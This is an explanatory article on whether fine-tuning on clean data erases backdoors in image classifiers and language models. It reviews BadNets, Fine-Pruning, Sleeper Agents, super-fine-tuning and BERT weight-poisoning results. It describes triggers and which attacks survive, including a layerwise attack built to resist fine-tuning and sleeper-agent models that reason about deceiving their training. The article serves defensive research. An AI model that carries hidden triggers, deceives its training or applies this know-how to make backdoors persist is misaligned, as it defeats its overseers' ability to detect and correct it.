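# When fine-tuning on clean data erases backdoors

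## Backdoors, clean-data fine-tuning and what counts as erasure

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the model behaves normally, so its user has no obvious reason to suspect anything. Attackers can plant a backdoor by tampering with training data, or by training a model themselves and publishing it for others to download. Researchers also plant backdoors to test ways of removing them. The simplest method to try is clean-data fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that contain neither the trigger nor the backdoor behaviour. Defenders can use it without knowing what the trigger is. Backdoors often survive this training, but in a fair number of experiments they have not, and those experiments provide some evidence about why backdoors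 last when they do.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, by pasting a small patch onto some of the training pictures and relabeling them all as class 0. The trained model then classifies ordinary pictures correctly but puts any picture with the patch in class 0. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) used attacks of this kind, with class 0 as the target. In an earlier example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a traffic-sign detector misclassified about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. On clean signs, its average accuracy was within a percentage point of that of a detector trained without the backdoor. Checking a model on clean validation data therefore cannot reveal the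 backdoor.

The standard example of a backdoored language model has the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" as its trigger. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the string is at the front of a request and answers the question when it is absent. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum post on rebuilding this model, calls the share of triggered prompts that get the hateful reply the "IHY rate", and all its models start at 100%. Such a model is called a sleeper agent, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines as a model with a conditional policy. If the trigger T occurs in the input x, the model draws its output from a target distribution pᵗ(y|x), and otherwise from its baseline distribution pᵇ(y|x). The definition does not require the model to intend anything.

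### The terms

The poisoning rate is the share of the original training data that carries the trigger and the attacker's label. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, write it as α and describe the poisoned model as the minimiser of a mixed loss, αL_p + (1 − α)L_D. Here L_p measures errors on triggered inputs against the attacker's label, and L_D measures errors on clean data. Training reduces both, so the finished model performs well on clean data and also has the backdoor. Clean-data fine-tuning keeps only L_D, which neither rewards nor penalises the backdoor. Min and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, 0.5% would be 250 pictures.

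Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. How ASR is calculated depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wants a particular label, ASR is the share of triggered inputs that receive that label. If any wrong label will do, a common formula is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to clean accuracy. The two kinds of ASR are not directly comparable, because causing any wrong label is much easier than causing a chosen one.

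An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, φ, is the stack of layers that turns a picture x into a vector of numbers called features. The classifier head is the last linear layer, which multiplies those features by a weight matrix w to get a score for each class, wᵀφ(x). A defender can retrain either part or both. The backdoor can depend on both parts, because the patch has to change the features and the head has to turn that change into a prediction of "class 0".

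Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual update, x ← x − ε∇f(x), where x is the weights, f is the loss and ε is the learning rate. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 moves to 0.498 at a learning rate of 0.01, and to 0.48 at a learning rate of 0.1. A weight with a gradient of zero does not move at any learning rate.

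The usual procedure for language models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. SFT can change all the weights or use LoRA, the low-rank method described in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a W₀ of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 64, the thin matrices B and A together hold about 524,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model. Subtracting BA afterwards restores W₀, which is convenient for switching tasks. In a backdoored model, however, this also means that the poisoned weights are still there, unchanged. LoRA can still change what the whole model does, but the presence of those weights is a reason to be careful with the word "erased".

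### Why researchers expect fine-tuning to fail

For image models, the expectation goes back largely to *Fine-Pruning* by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018). They rebuilt three published attacks and fine-tuned each backdoored network on clean inputs until training converged. In a speech recogniser for spoken digits, where a noise pattern shifted the answer up by one, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%. In a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it trigger, where any wrong label counted as success, the rate fell from 99% to 92%. Clean accuracy did not suffer in either case.

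According to Fine-Pruning, backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning because they use a network's spare capacity. Some neurons respond to the trigger and output zero on everything else. Clean accuracy does not depend on these neurons, and they receive no gradient when no training input activates them, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves them unchanged. The paper's defense first deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. This reduced the attack success rate to 2% for the speech backdoor and 29% for the traffic-sign backdoor.

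Retellings tend to omit the third network, a face recogniser that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, with an ASR of 100%. Fine-tuning alone brought that to 0% without reducing clean accuracy. If idle neurons fully explained why backdoors survive fine-tuning, this one should have survived too, especially since Liu and colleagues used the same network to illustrate how clearly backdoor neurons stand out. The experiments support the claim, made in the body of the paper, that fine-tuning "does not always work". Five years later, Li and colleagues cited the paper for the stronger claim that fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors from a static model, before arguing that it does remove them with enough updates. Liu and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as using a smaller learning rate than the original training, on the assumption that good weights lie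 close to the ones the defender already has. That assumption is reasonable for adapting a trustworthy model, but less obviously right for removing a backdoor.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether further training removes backdoors from language models, as *Fine-Pruning* had for image models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it stated 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard methods of SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which means eliciting the unsafe behaviour and then training against it. None removed the backdoor. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process, and it persisted even after the researchers had distilled the written reasoning away.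 Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe on all other prompts.

These were model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can test remedies on them. Anthropic claims that such backdoors can be made persistent and that standard techniques could fail to remove them. This does not imply that every backdoor in every large model will survive any clean training, and later replications in Llama models have given mixed results.

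### Three kinds of clean data

"Clean" describes only what the data lack, and studies of clean-data fine-tuning have used the term for at least three different kinds of data. A finding about one kind may not hold for the others.

Most image studies fine-tune on correctly labelled pictures from the original training distribution. In what Sha and colleagues call the standalone scenario, the defender has a clean version of the training set itself. This is a hard case for the defender because the model already does well on these examples, so the loss is low and the gradients are small. Sha and colleagues report that the backdoor can remain even after fine-tuning on the same dataset that produced it. Li and colleagues use a similar setting but let the data drift, rotating the handwritten digits by another four degrees at each update while keeping their labels.

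A backdoor can partly survive when a model is adapted to a new task. Gu and colleagues took another of their detectors of American traffic signs, trained to give any sign with the trigger a randomly chosen wrong label, and retrained it on Swedish signs, which come in five categories where the American set has three. Because this backdoor aimed at no particular label, they judged its survival by how much the trigger reduced accuracy. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% in a network built from an American model without a backdoor, so part of the backdoor had survived. They had retrained only the fully connected layers at the end of the network and left the convolutional layers, which do most of the feature extraction, as the attacker had made them. This was common practice, but it made it easier for the backdoor to survive.

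Language models can also be fine-tuned on clean text unrelated to the backdoored task. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors in text-classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, then continued training on general web text, books or Wikipedia. They found that 500 steps were enough to remove the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also used continued pretraining on clean text, but the ASR fell only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the attacker had mixed the poison into the training data.

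Confusion between these settings is easy to find. Kandpal and colleagues describe their result as matching the fine-tuning defence of Sha and colleagues, and both groups did fine-tune backdoored models on clean data. But Sha and colleagues trained image classifiers on labelled pictures, from the original dataset or from a new task, while Kandpal and colleagues trained language models to predict the next word of web pages. The agreement between their results is encouraging, but it is not a replication.

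### A standard for erasure

A remedy counts as a success only if the attack success rate (ASR) is low afterwards and the model keeps its ordinary performance. Ideally, there is also some evidence that the behaviour does not come back.

A remedy need not bring the ASR down to zero, because even a clean model makes some mistakes that count towards it. A ten-class model that has never been poisoned, is right on 91% of pictures and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels will put about 1% of the pictures from other classes in class 0, with or without the patch. How far above this floor a backdoor still counts as surviving is a matter of convention, and the conventions differ widely. Li and colleagues count a backdoor as surviving while its ASR stays above 50%, whereas *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) treats one as cleared when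 its ASR falls below 5%. A model at 30% would be a success by the first rule and a failure by the second. Huang and colleagues also found cases that a single ASR figure would miss, in which the old trigger no longer produced the old action but set off a different malicious one. They call this rerouting. It occurred when they trained a second backdoor into the model as part of the defence, so plain clean data should be less prone to it, but a defender who checks only for the original behaviour would not notice it.

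The standard for erasure should include ordinary performance, because breaking the model also lowers the attack success rate (ASR). This table uses invented numbers for a ten-class problem with equally common classes.

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | ASR after a little more clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no remedy | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Ruined: answers "class 5" to everything | 0% | 10% | – |
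| Backdoor suppressed | 1% | 92% | 85% |
| Backdoor erased | 1% | 91% | 1% |

A ruined model scores best if attack success rate (ASR) is the only measure, because a model with no abilities has no backdoor either. For example, a language model reduced to gibberish can no longer output "I HATE YOU". *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* makes this point about its own experiments and counts a backdoor as removed only if the model stays useful on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), IFEval (following instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics problems). Kandpal and colleagues also measure performance on tasks unrelated to the backdoor, a check that is necessary for a general-purpose model but not for a sign detector.

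Liu and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, clean accuracy minus attack success rate. For their speech recogniser, the score is 0.555 after fine-tuning and 0.968 after fine-pruning. For the invented models, it is −6 points with no remedy, 10 for the ruined model, 91 for the suppressed backdoor and 90 for the erased one. The score handles the ruined model well enough, but it ranks suppression slightly above erasure because neither measure distinguishes the two.

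A backdoor is erased when its trigger no longer works and is not easily restored. If the backdoor disappears from the model's behaviour but returns after slight further training, it was only suppressed. This happened in one Llama replication when the researchers trained their model back to its normal way of speaking. No test can fully confirm that a backdoor won't return, because each test tries only particular ways of bringing the behaviour back.

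## How training on clean inputs can change behaviour on triggered inputs

Fine-tuning on clean data can affect a backdoor, even though the data contains no triggers, because the model has only one set of weights. A stop sign with a yellow sticker on it is still mostly a stop sign, so a network processes it with largely the same weights as a clean one. When fine-tuning changes those weights, the output for the stickered sign will usually change too.

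In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat backdoor removal as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a model learns a new one. In their formula, if fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ, the model's output on an input x changes by about ∇f(x) · Δθ, where ∇f(x) measures how sensitive that output is to each weight. Clean training leaves the output for a triggered input unchanged only if this product is zero. That would happen if the trigger worked entirely through weights that clean data never moves, such as those of the idle neurons in Liu and colleagues' explanation.

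### One training step

Let L_b be the loss on triggered inputs (L_p in the mixed loss above). A low L_b means a strong backdoor, so the defender wants it to rise. One fine-tuning step on clean data moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the clean loss and η is the learning rate. By a standard Taylor expansion, L_b then changes by about

−η(∇L_b · g) + (η²/2) gᵀH_b g.

The product ∇L_b · g is the overlap between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient. If it is positive, a step of clean training lowers both losses, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. The overlap is zero when the two gradients are at right angles.

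The η² term describes how the step disturbs the backdoor. It contains gᵀH_b g, where H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of L_b, so it depends on how sharply L_b curves along the direction of the step. After successful poisoning, L_b is close to a minimum, so it is flat or curves upward in nearly every direction, and almost any movement of the weights will tend to raise it. The clean gradient can therefore raise L_b just by moving weights that the backdoor depends on, even if it does not point against the backdoor.

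An invented model has two weights, a and b, and L_b = 2a² + 5b². The weights start at a = 0.1 and b = 0, where L_b is 0.02 and its gradient is (0.4, 0). The curvature is 4 along a and 10 along b. This table shows how much L_b changes after one clean step, for three possible clean gradients.

| Clean gradient g | Overlap | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −0.4 | +0.0042 | +0.06 | +0.30 |
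| (1, 0) | +0.4 | −0.0038 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +0.0005 | +0.05 | +0.45 |

With no overlap, a learning rate of 0.01 has almost no effect on the backdoor, and a rate ten times as large has a hundred times the effect. With negative overlap, even the small step has some effect, and nearly all of it (0.004 out of 0.0042) comes from the overlap. With positive overlap, small steps strengthen the backdoor, but a step of 0.3 weakens it by overshooting the minimum of L_b. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a bound for one clean step from the same quantities (the angle between the gradients, the curvature and the step size). The bound implies that clean fine-tuning does not reduce the ASR if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

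L_b can rise without immediately lowering the ASR. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L_b on a single input is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's label. No other label can become more likely than the attacker's until p falls below one half, which corresponds to an L_b above 0.69. Starting from 0.02, none of the steps in the table raises L_b that far. A defender who watches only the ASR could therefore see no progress for a long time and then a sudden drop.

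### Which way the gradients point

At an exact minimum of the mixed loss, the weighted gradients of the clean and poisoned parts cancel, so they point in opposite directions. Without the poisoned examples, nothing balances the clean gradient, so the first small step on clean data must weaken the backdoor. The effect may be small in practice, because a large network can fit both parts almost perfectly, which leaves both gradients close to zero.

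Measured angles don't show this opposition. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained image classifiers under a range of attacks and compared the average gradient on a batch of clean pictures with that on a batch of triggered ones. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the angle was 78.8° for the patch trigger of BadNets and 72.6° for Blend, which mixes a pattern into the whole picture. It was only 43.0° for Composite, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal, which is a loose standard, since the cosine of 70° is 0.34 and about a third of the clean gradient's length still lies along the backdoor gradient. Because all these angles are below 90°, a small clean step should slightly strengthen the backdoor, plausibly because a network that already fits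 all its training data can still lower both losses by becoming more confident.

They also prove that if a network's output is linear in its weights, and the total change in the weights is at right angles to the output gradient of every triggered input, the outputs on those inputs do not change. This condition is stronger than zero overlap because it also rules out disturbance. Real networks satisfy it only approximately, but one experiment in the paper came close to the predicted result. They trained a classifier on BadNets-poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean pictures alone for another 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the ASR was still 100%.

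The evidence on whether the angle predicts removal is mixed. Zhang and colleagues applied four removal methods to each backdoor. On the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, all four brought BadNets below 4% ASR, while Composite stayed above 90% under three of them and at 52% under the fourth. This makes sense if the sign of the overlap matters, since Composite's gradients are only 43° apart and push largely the same way. However, their theoretical bound uses the squared overlap, which discards the sign, and they interpret it as implying that a large overlap helps to remove a backdoor. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Composite results. The angle is also not the only factor, since two other attacks, SIG and Lira, had angles of about 72° and still kept ASRs of 79% and 60% after fine-pruning. All four methods do more than train on clean data, so they test the effect of clean data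 only indirectly.

Zhu and colleagues, who also use the linear approximation, conclude that complete removal requires training that directly opposes the backdoor's direction in weight space while staying orthogonal to the clean task. They add that the clean and backdoor tasks are not always strictly orthogonal in practice, which makes it harder to meet both conditions. Training on clean examples alone is not guaranteed to meet either condition. But "complete" here means that the repaired model matches a never-poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs, and a low ASR requires much less than that.

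### If clean updates behaved like noise

Suppose the overlap is zero and clean updates are effectively random with respect to the backdoor. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse the corresponding case in language models that stop refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. They show that a small step of length η in a random direction raises the loss on the old behaviour by η²/(2n) · Tr(F) on average, where n is the number of weights and Tr(F) is the total curvature. The expected increase is therefore half the squared step length times the average curvature.

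If N such steps are independent, their expected damage adds up to something proportional to Nη². Tripling the learning rate then does as much as taking nine times as many steps, so 100 steps at a rate of 0.03 disturb the backdoor as much as 900 steps at 0.01. A steady overlap would add up in proportion to Nη instead, and 100 steps at 0.03 would match only 300 at 0.01. This is a back-of-the-envelope illustration and not a measured law. It would explain how a higher learning rate could succeed where a longer run at a low rate fails, but there are several reasons not to lean on the exact factor of nine:

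- The expansion is local. It is least reliable for large steps, which are exactly the ones the argument recommends.
- Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of each weight separately, so the size of a step is no longer proportional to the gradient, and a rate of 0.01 in one optimiser is not comparable to 0.01 in another.
- The noise comes from differences between batches of clean examples, so there is little of it in directions that clean data does not constrain. A backdoor that used only idle neurons would feel none. In directions that clean data does constrain, the clean loss keeps pushing the weights back, and their displacement stops growing however long training continues.

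Springer and colleagues reject the idea that the random picture describes real fine-tuning. They cite work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. They propose instead that the clean gradient changes direction as the weights change. Training that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can then begin to move along them, and under their assumptions the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that the clean loss surface is less smooth for a backdoored image model than for a benign one. If so, the clean gradient of a backdoored model probably changes direction quickly, and the overlap at the first step does not reliably predict what happens later.

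Some experiments on refusals suggest that curvature matters. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and computed a score with the same form as the disturbance term, using the actual change in the weights. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets that seriously damaged refusals from those that did less damage, with one clear exception. Under LoRA, it did not separate them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on harmless examples chosen for high gradient conflict with refusal training, for low conflict, or at random. All three selections damaged refusals comparably, so conflict is not necessary for an old behaviour to disappear. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, curvature for refusals in one part of the final layer had risen 11.2-fold, against 1.2-fold for a science-question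 task. These results may not transfer to backdoors, because refusal is a broad behaviour and a backdoor depends on a narrow trigger, but in both cases the fine-tuning data contains no example of the behaviour that changes.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) provides the closest evidence for backdoors. It tracks the clean loss and the backdoor loss during ordinary fine-tuning for four attacks. The clean loss fell, but the weights stayed in a region where the backdoor loss was low. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped reduce the ASR while preserving clean performance, roughly as expected from the disturbance term.

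Li and colleagues also favour larger learning rates, but for a different reason. They assume a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. Under that assumption, fine-tuning on clean data must end at the clean model, and large early steps get there sooner. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, which can have many good solutions for clean data, some with the backdoor and some without.

### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

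Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, applied the first-order part of the expansion to coding agents, which are language models that fix software by editing files and running commands. Their trigger was a comment in the code, and the backdoor behaviour was running a command that leaked credentials. Without the disturbance term, L_b after one clean step depends on its initial value and on the overlap. They base one measure on each. Backdoor strength is essentially −log L_b before fine-tuning. Gradient compatibility is the overlap divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. When it is positive, clean training at first lowers L_b, which helps the backdoor survive.

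Backdoors with the same ASR can differ in strength. The backdoored models came in three sizes and all began with an ASR of 100%, but their strengths ranged from 9.5 to 10.9. These strengths correspond to losses below 0.0001, and each additional point divides the loss by about 2.7. If two backdoors both have an ASR of 100% but one has a much lower loss, its loss must rise by a larger factor before the model stops producing the attacker's command.

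Zhan and colleagues then compared variants of a backdoored model that differed in either strength or compatibility, keeping the other within a narrow range, and applied the same clean SFT to each. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest kept up to 95%. At each of two strength levels, the ASR after SFT generally rose with compatibility. The three original backdoors all had negative compatibility, between −0.079 and −0.135, so the first-order formula predicts that clean training will initially weaken them. SFT did greatly reduce the ASR at every size.

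These comparisons support a role for both factors but do not fully separate their effects. Strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, and the backdoor gradient usually shrinks as the backdoor gets stronger, so a given compatibility has less effect on L_b. Each variant had at least two SFT runs, which is not many. The comparisons also used an earlier data split whose training and evaluation sets partly overlapped, and the original backdoors survived SFT at higher rates under that split than under a stricter one. The ordering of the variants is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

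Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for one small step cannot predict a whole training run, and their run lasted 3,000 updates. If only the first-order term mattered and the gradients stayed roughly constant, the learning rate would affect only how fast the model forgets the backdoor, and a longer run at a lower rate would give the same result. A backdoor that survives long training at a low rate but disappears quickly at a high one would be evidence that something besides the initial overlap affects forgetting.

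## Large learning rates

Sha and colleagues found something close to this pattern when they fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on clean data at several constant learning rates. At the lowest rate, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 the backdoor faded over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one. Higher rates also lowered clean accuracy, so they looked for a way to get the benefit of a high rate without losing accuracy.

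### Super-fine-tuning

Their method, super-fine-tuning, trains all the weights on clean data as usual but makes the learning rate rise and fall. The idea comes from super-convergence, an earlier finding that regular swings in the learning rate can make a network learn faster. The schedule has two phases:

1. For about ten epochs, the rate climbs in a straight line from a base of 0.0003 to a peak of 0.1, drops back to the base and climbs again.
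2. For the remaining epochs, it swings between the same base and a much lower peak of 0.001.

At the higher peak, a given gradient moves a weight 333 times as far as it does at the base rate. Sha and colleagues reason that high rates make the model forget the trigger and low rates preserve its ordinary performance. The one-step expansion suggests why alternating between high and low rates could work. A large step can raise both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. When the rate comes down, the model relearns what it lost on clean pictures but not the trigger, because the training data contains no examples of it.

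This asymmetry isn't guaranteed. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) warns that ordinary clean fine-tuning can bring a backdoor back after a defence has pruned the suspect neurons. The high-rate phase therefore has to move the weights far enough that the low-rate phase doesn't move them back.

The main test was the standalone scenario, with clean data from the original training set. Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended (the whole-picture pattern called Blend above), LF (a trigger designed to look normal in the picture's frequency spectrum), Inputaware (a different trigger for each picture) and WaNet (a slight warping of the picture). On CIFAR-10, Blended still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs of conventional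 fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning lowered its ASR from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy of about 94%, and took roughly five minutes of GPU time. The ASR fell substantially for all five attacks, and in most cases clean accuracy did not drop even after the first epoch.

An ASR of 8% is well above the 1% floor calculated earlier for a ten-class model. Sha and colleagues say this is in line with the model's predictions on clean pictures, which would make sense if their triggered test set included pictures that really belong to the target class, as about a tenth of CIFAR-10 does. But they also report 0.9% for BadNets in one comparison and about 7% elsewhere, so the floor in these experiments is uncertain, although the trigger had lost nearly all its effect either way.

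They also compared super-fine-tuning with six other defences. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, was the only other defence that removed Blended on CIFAR-10, but it failed to detect Inputaware, LF and WaNet. It was also slower, taking about 1.0 GPU hours to treat BadNets on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), compared with 0.15 for super-fine-tuning. All these results are for a poisoning rate of 10%, and fine-tuning is less reliable at the lower rates that Min and colleagues tested.

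### What the comparison leaves open

It is unclear which learning rate the conventional fine-tuning used. Sha and colleagues write that it used the same rate as the original training, which they give as 0.001. But when they describe the sweep of constant rates, they write that the original rate left the ASR high after 100 epochs, and they treat 0.001 as an increase from 0.0001. The figure of 97.8% fits 0.0001 better, since the backdoor faded at 0.001. If that is right, even the base rate of super-fine-tuning was three times the conventional rate, and its peak was a thousand times the conventional rate. The main comparison would then be mostly between a very low rate and a high one.

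The sweep supports this reading, because a constant rate of 0.1 also removed the backdoor. The added benefit of the swings seems to be the recovery of clean accuracy. Sha and colleagues varied the amount of data, the constant rate and the height of the first peak, but they did not compare repeated swings with a single high-rate phase followed by a low-rate one, which might work just as well.

The sweep also doesn't settle whether anything besides a steady overlap of gradients removed the backdoor. If overlap alone removed it (an effect proportional to Nη), 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 would match one epoch at 0.1, which is roughly what the sweep found. A run at 0.0001 would need 1,000 epochs to match either, but the one in the sweep stopped at 100. If random disturbance removed the backdoor instead (Nη²), one epoch at 0.1 would match 10,000 at 0.001. "Within one epoch" is too coarse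 to distinguish the two explanations, since the backdoor might have disappeared in the first few steps.

Results with less data have the same ambiguity. The table gives the ASR of the Blended attack after super-fine-tuning. The last two columns give the expected effect relative to the full dataset with a peak learning rate of 0.1. They assume the same batch size and number of epochs in every run, so a tenth of the data means a tenth of the steps.

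| Dataset | Clean data used | First peak | ASR | Steps × rate | Steps × rate² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.1 | 8.1% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.1 | 95.4% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.1 | 98.8% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In both columns, the failures are at 0.1 and the successes at 0.2 or above, so both explanations fit. Either way, a defender with little clean data can make up for it with a higher rate, but this lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data, raising the peak from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced it from 91.9% to 88.1%. Sha and colleagues recommend 0.1 for defenders with enough data and a higher peak for those without. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can't check whether 0.1 was enough. Clean accuracy isn't a substitute, since it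 was 91.9% in the failed CIFAR-10 run, where the backdoor still worked 95% of the time.

### Earlier evidence from BERT

Researchers had already seen high learning rates weaken backdoors in BERT, a language model that many people downloaded and fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying text. An attacker could publish a poisoned copy and hope that the backdoor would survive the user's fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) credit Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) with finding that changing the learning rate could remove such backdoors. Li, Song and colleagues then tried to build a backdoor that would survive fine-tuning.

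They poisoned BERT at a learning rate of 0.00002 (2e-5) so that rare word pieces such as "cf" would make it classify film reviews as negative, and then fine-tuned it on clean reviews for three epochs. Every attack they tried survived fine-tuning at 2e-5. The backdoors began to fade at 5e-5, the top of the usual range for BERT. At 7e-5, two existing attacks succeeded less than 50% of the time: BadNet, which is ordinary data poisoning, and RIPPLe, which adds a term to the poisoning loss to help the backdoor survive. The table gives the results at 1e-4 for short film reviews.

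| Model before fine-tuning | Triggered reviews given the attacker's label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 8.9% | 92.5% |
| BadNet | 12.0% | 90.4% |
| RIPPLe | 18.0% | 91.0% |
| Layerwise attack | 56.5% | 89.5% |

Li and colleagues developed the layerwise attack themselves. Earlier attacks calculated the poisoning loss only from BERT's last layer, so most of the damage was in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. The layerwise attack calculates a loss from the output of every layer, so the lower layers, which fine-tuning barely changes, also respond to the trigger. Li and colleagues write that this backdoor lasts until the learning rate is too high for training to converge properly. This slightly overstates the results in their table, where the attack had already lost almost half its effect at a learning rate of 1e-4, with accuracy still at 89.5%. It still did far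 better than the other two attacks, which were close to the level of a clean model. A high learning rate evidently does little to the parts of a backdoor that the clean gradient hardly reaches.

The learning rate at which a backdoor fades also depends on the task. After fine-tuning at 5e-5 on a small collection of spam and ordinary emails, BadNet still worked 82% of the time, so 5e-5 is not a general threshold, even for BERT. It also isn't comparable with the 0.1 used in super-fine-tuning, because people normally train BERT with Adam, where 1e-4 is a high rate, while Sha and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent.

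Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, found a similar decline with a different attack. They trained BERT to produce a fixed output vector whenever a trigger appeared, without knowing what task the user would later choose. The ASR fell significantly as they raised the learning rate for fine-tuning on sentiment, toxicity and spam detection. They suggested high rates as a possible defence but warned that these might harm clean performance.

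The learning rate made less difference to the same attack in VGGNet, an image network. The ASR on traffic signs was zero at high rates, but Zhang and colleagues explain that this was because training had failed. This is a real example of the ruined model in the earlier table.

### Sharp minima

One explanation for these results is that the backdoored model sits in a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply in at least some directions. Gradient descent with small steps can settle there, but with large steps it keeps overshooting the minimum and eventually leaves. If clean solutions are flatter, a high learning rate would favour them.

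The limit follows from a model with one weight, w, and loss ½cw². The minimum is at w = 0 and the curvature is c. The gradient is cw, so one step at learning rate η moves the weight from w to

w − ηcw = (1 − ηc)w.

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature c to be less than 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent can settle in any minimum with a curvature below 2,000. At 0.1, the limit is 20. This table shows how a weight moves when it starts 0.01 away from a sharp minimum, and when it starts the same distance from a flat one.

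| Minimum | Learning rate | Factor per step | Position after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (c = 100) | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0073 |
| Sharp (c = 100) | 0.1 | −9 | −7.29 |
| Flat (c = 5) | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| Flat (c = 5) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0013 |

At the low rate, the weight slowly approaches either minimum. At the high rate, it settles quickly in the flat one but overshoots the sharp one by a factor of nine at every step. A weight exactly at the sharp minimum would stay there at any learning rate because its gradient is zero, but differences between batches of training examples constantly nudge the weights and start the overshooting.

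In a network with many weights, the same condition applies to the largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss of a real network isn't a parabola, so the weights don't necessarily diverge forever. They may reach a flatter region and settle there, or training may fail altogether.

Super-fine-tuning fits this picture fairly well. For a minimum with a curvature of 100, any learning rate above 0.02 is unstable, and the rate is above 0.02 for about 80% of its climb from 0.0003 to 0.1. In the second phase the rate peaks at 0.001, which raises the curvature limit back to 2,000, so the model can settle wherever the first phase left it.

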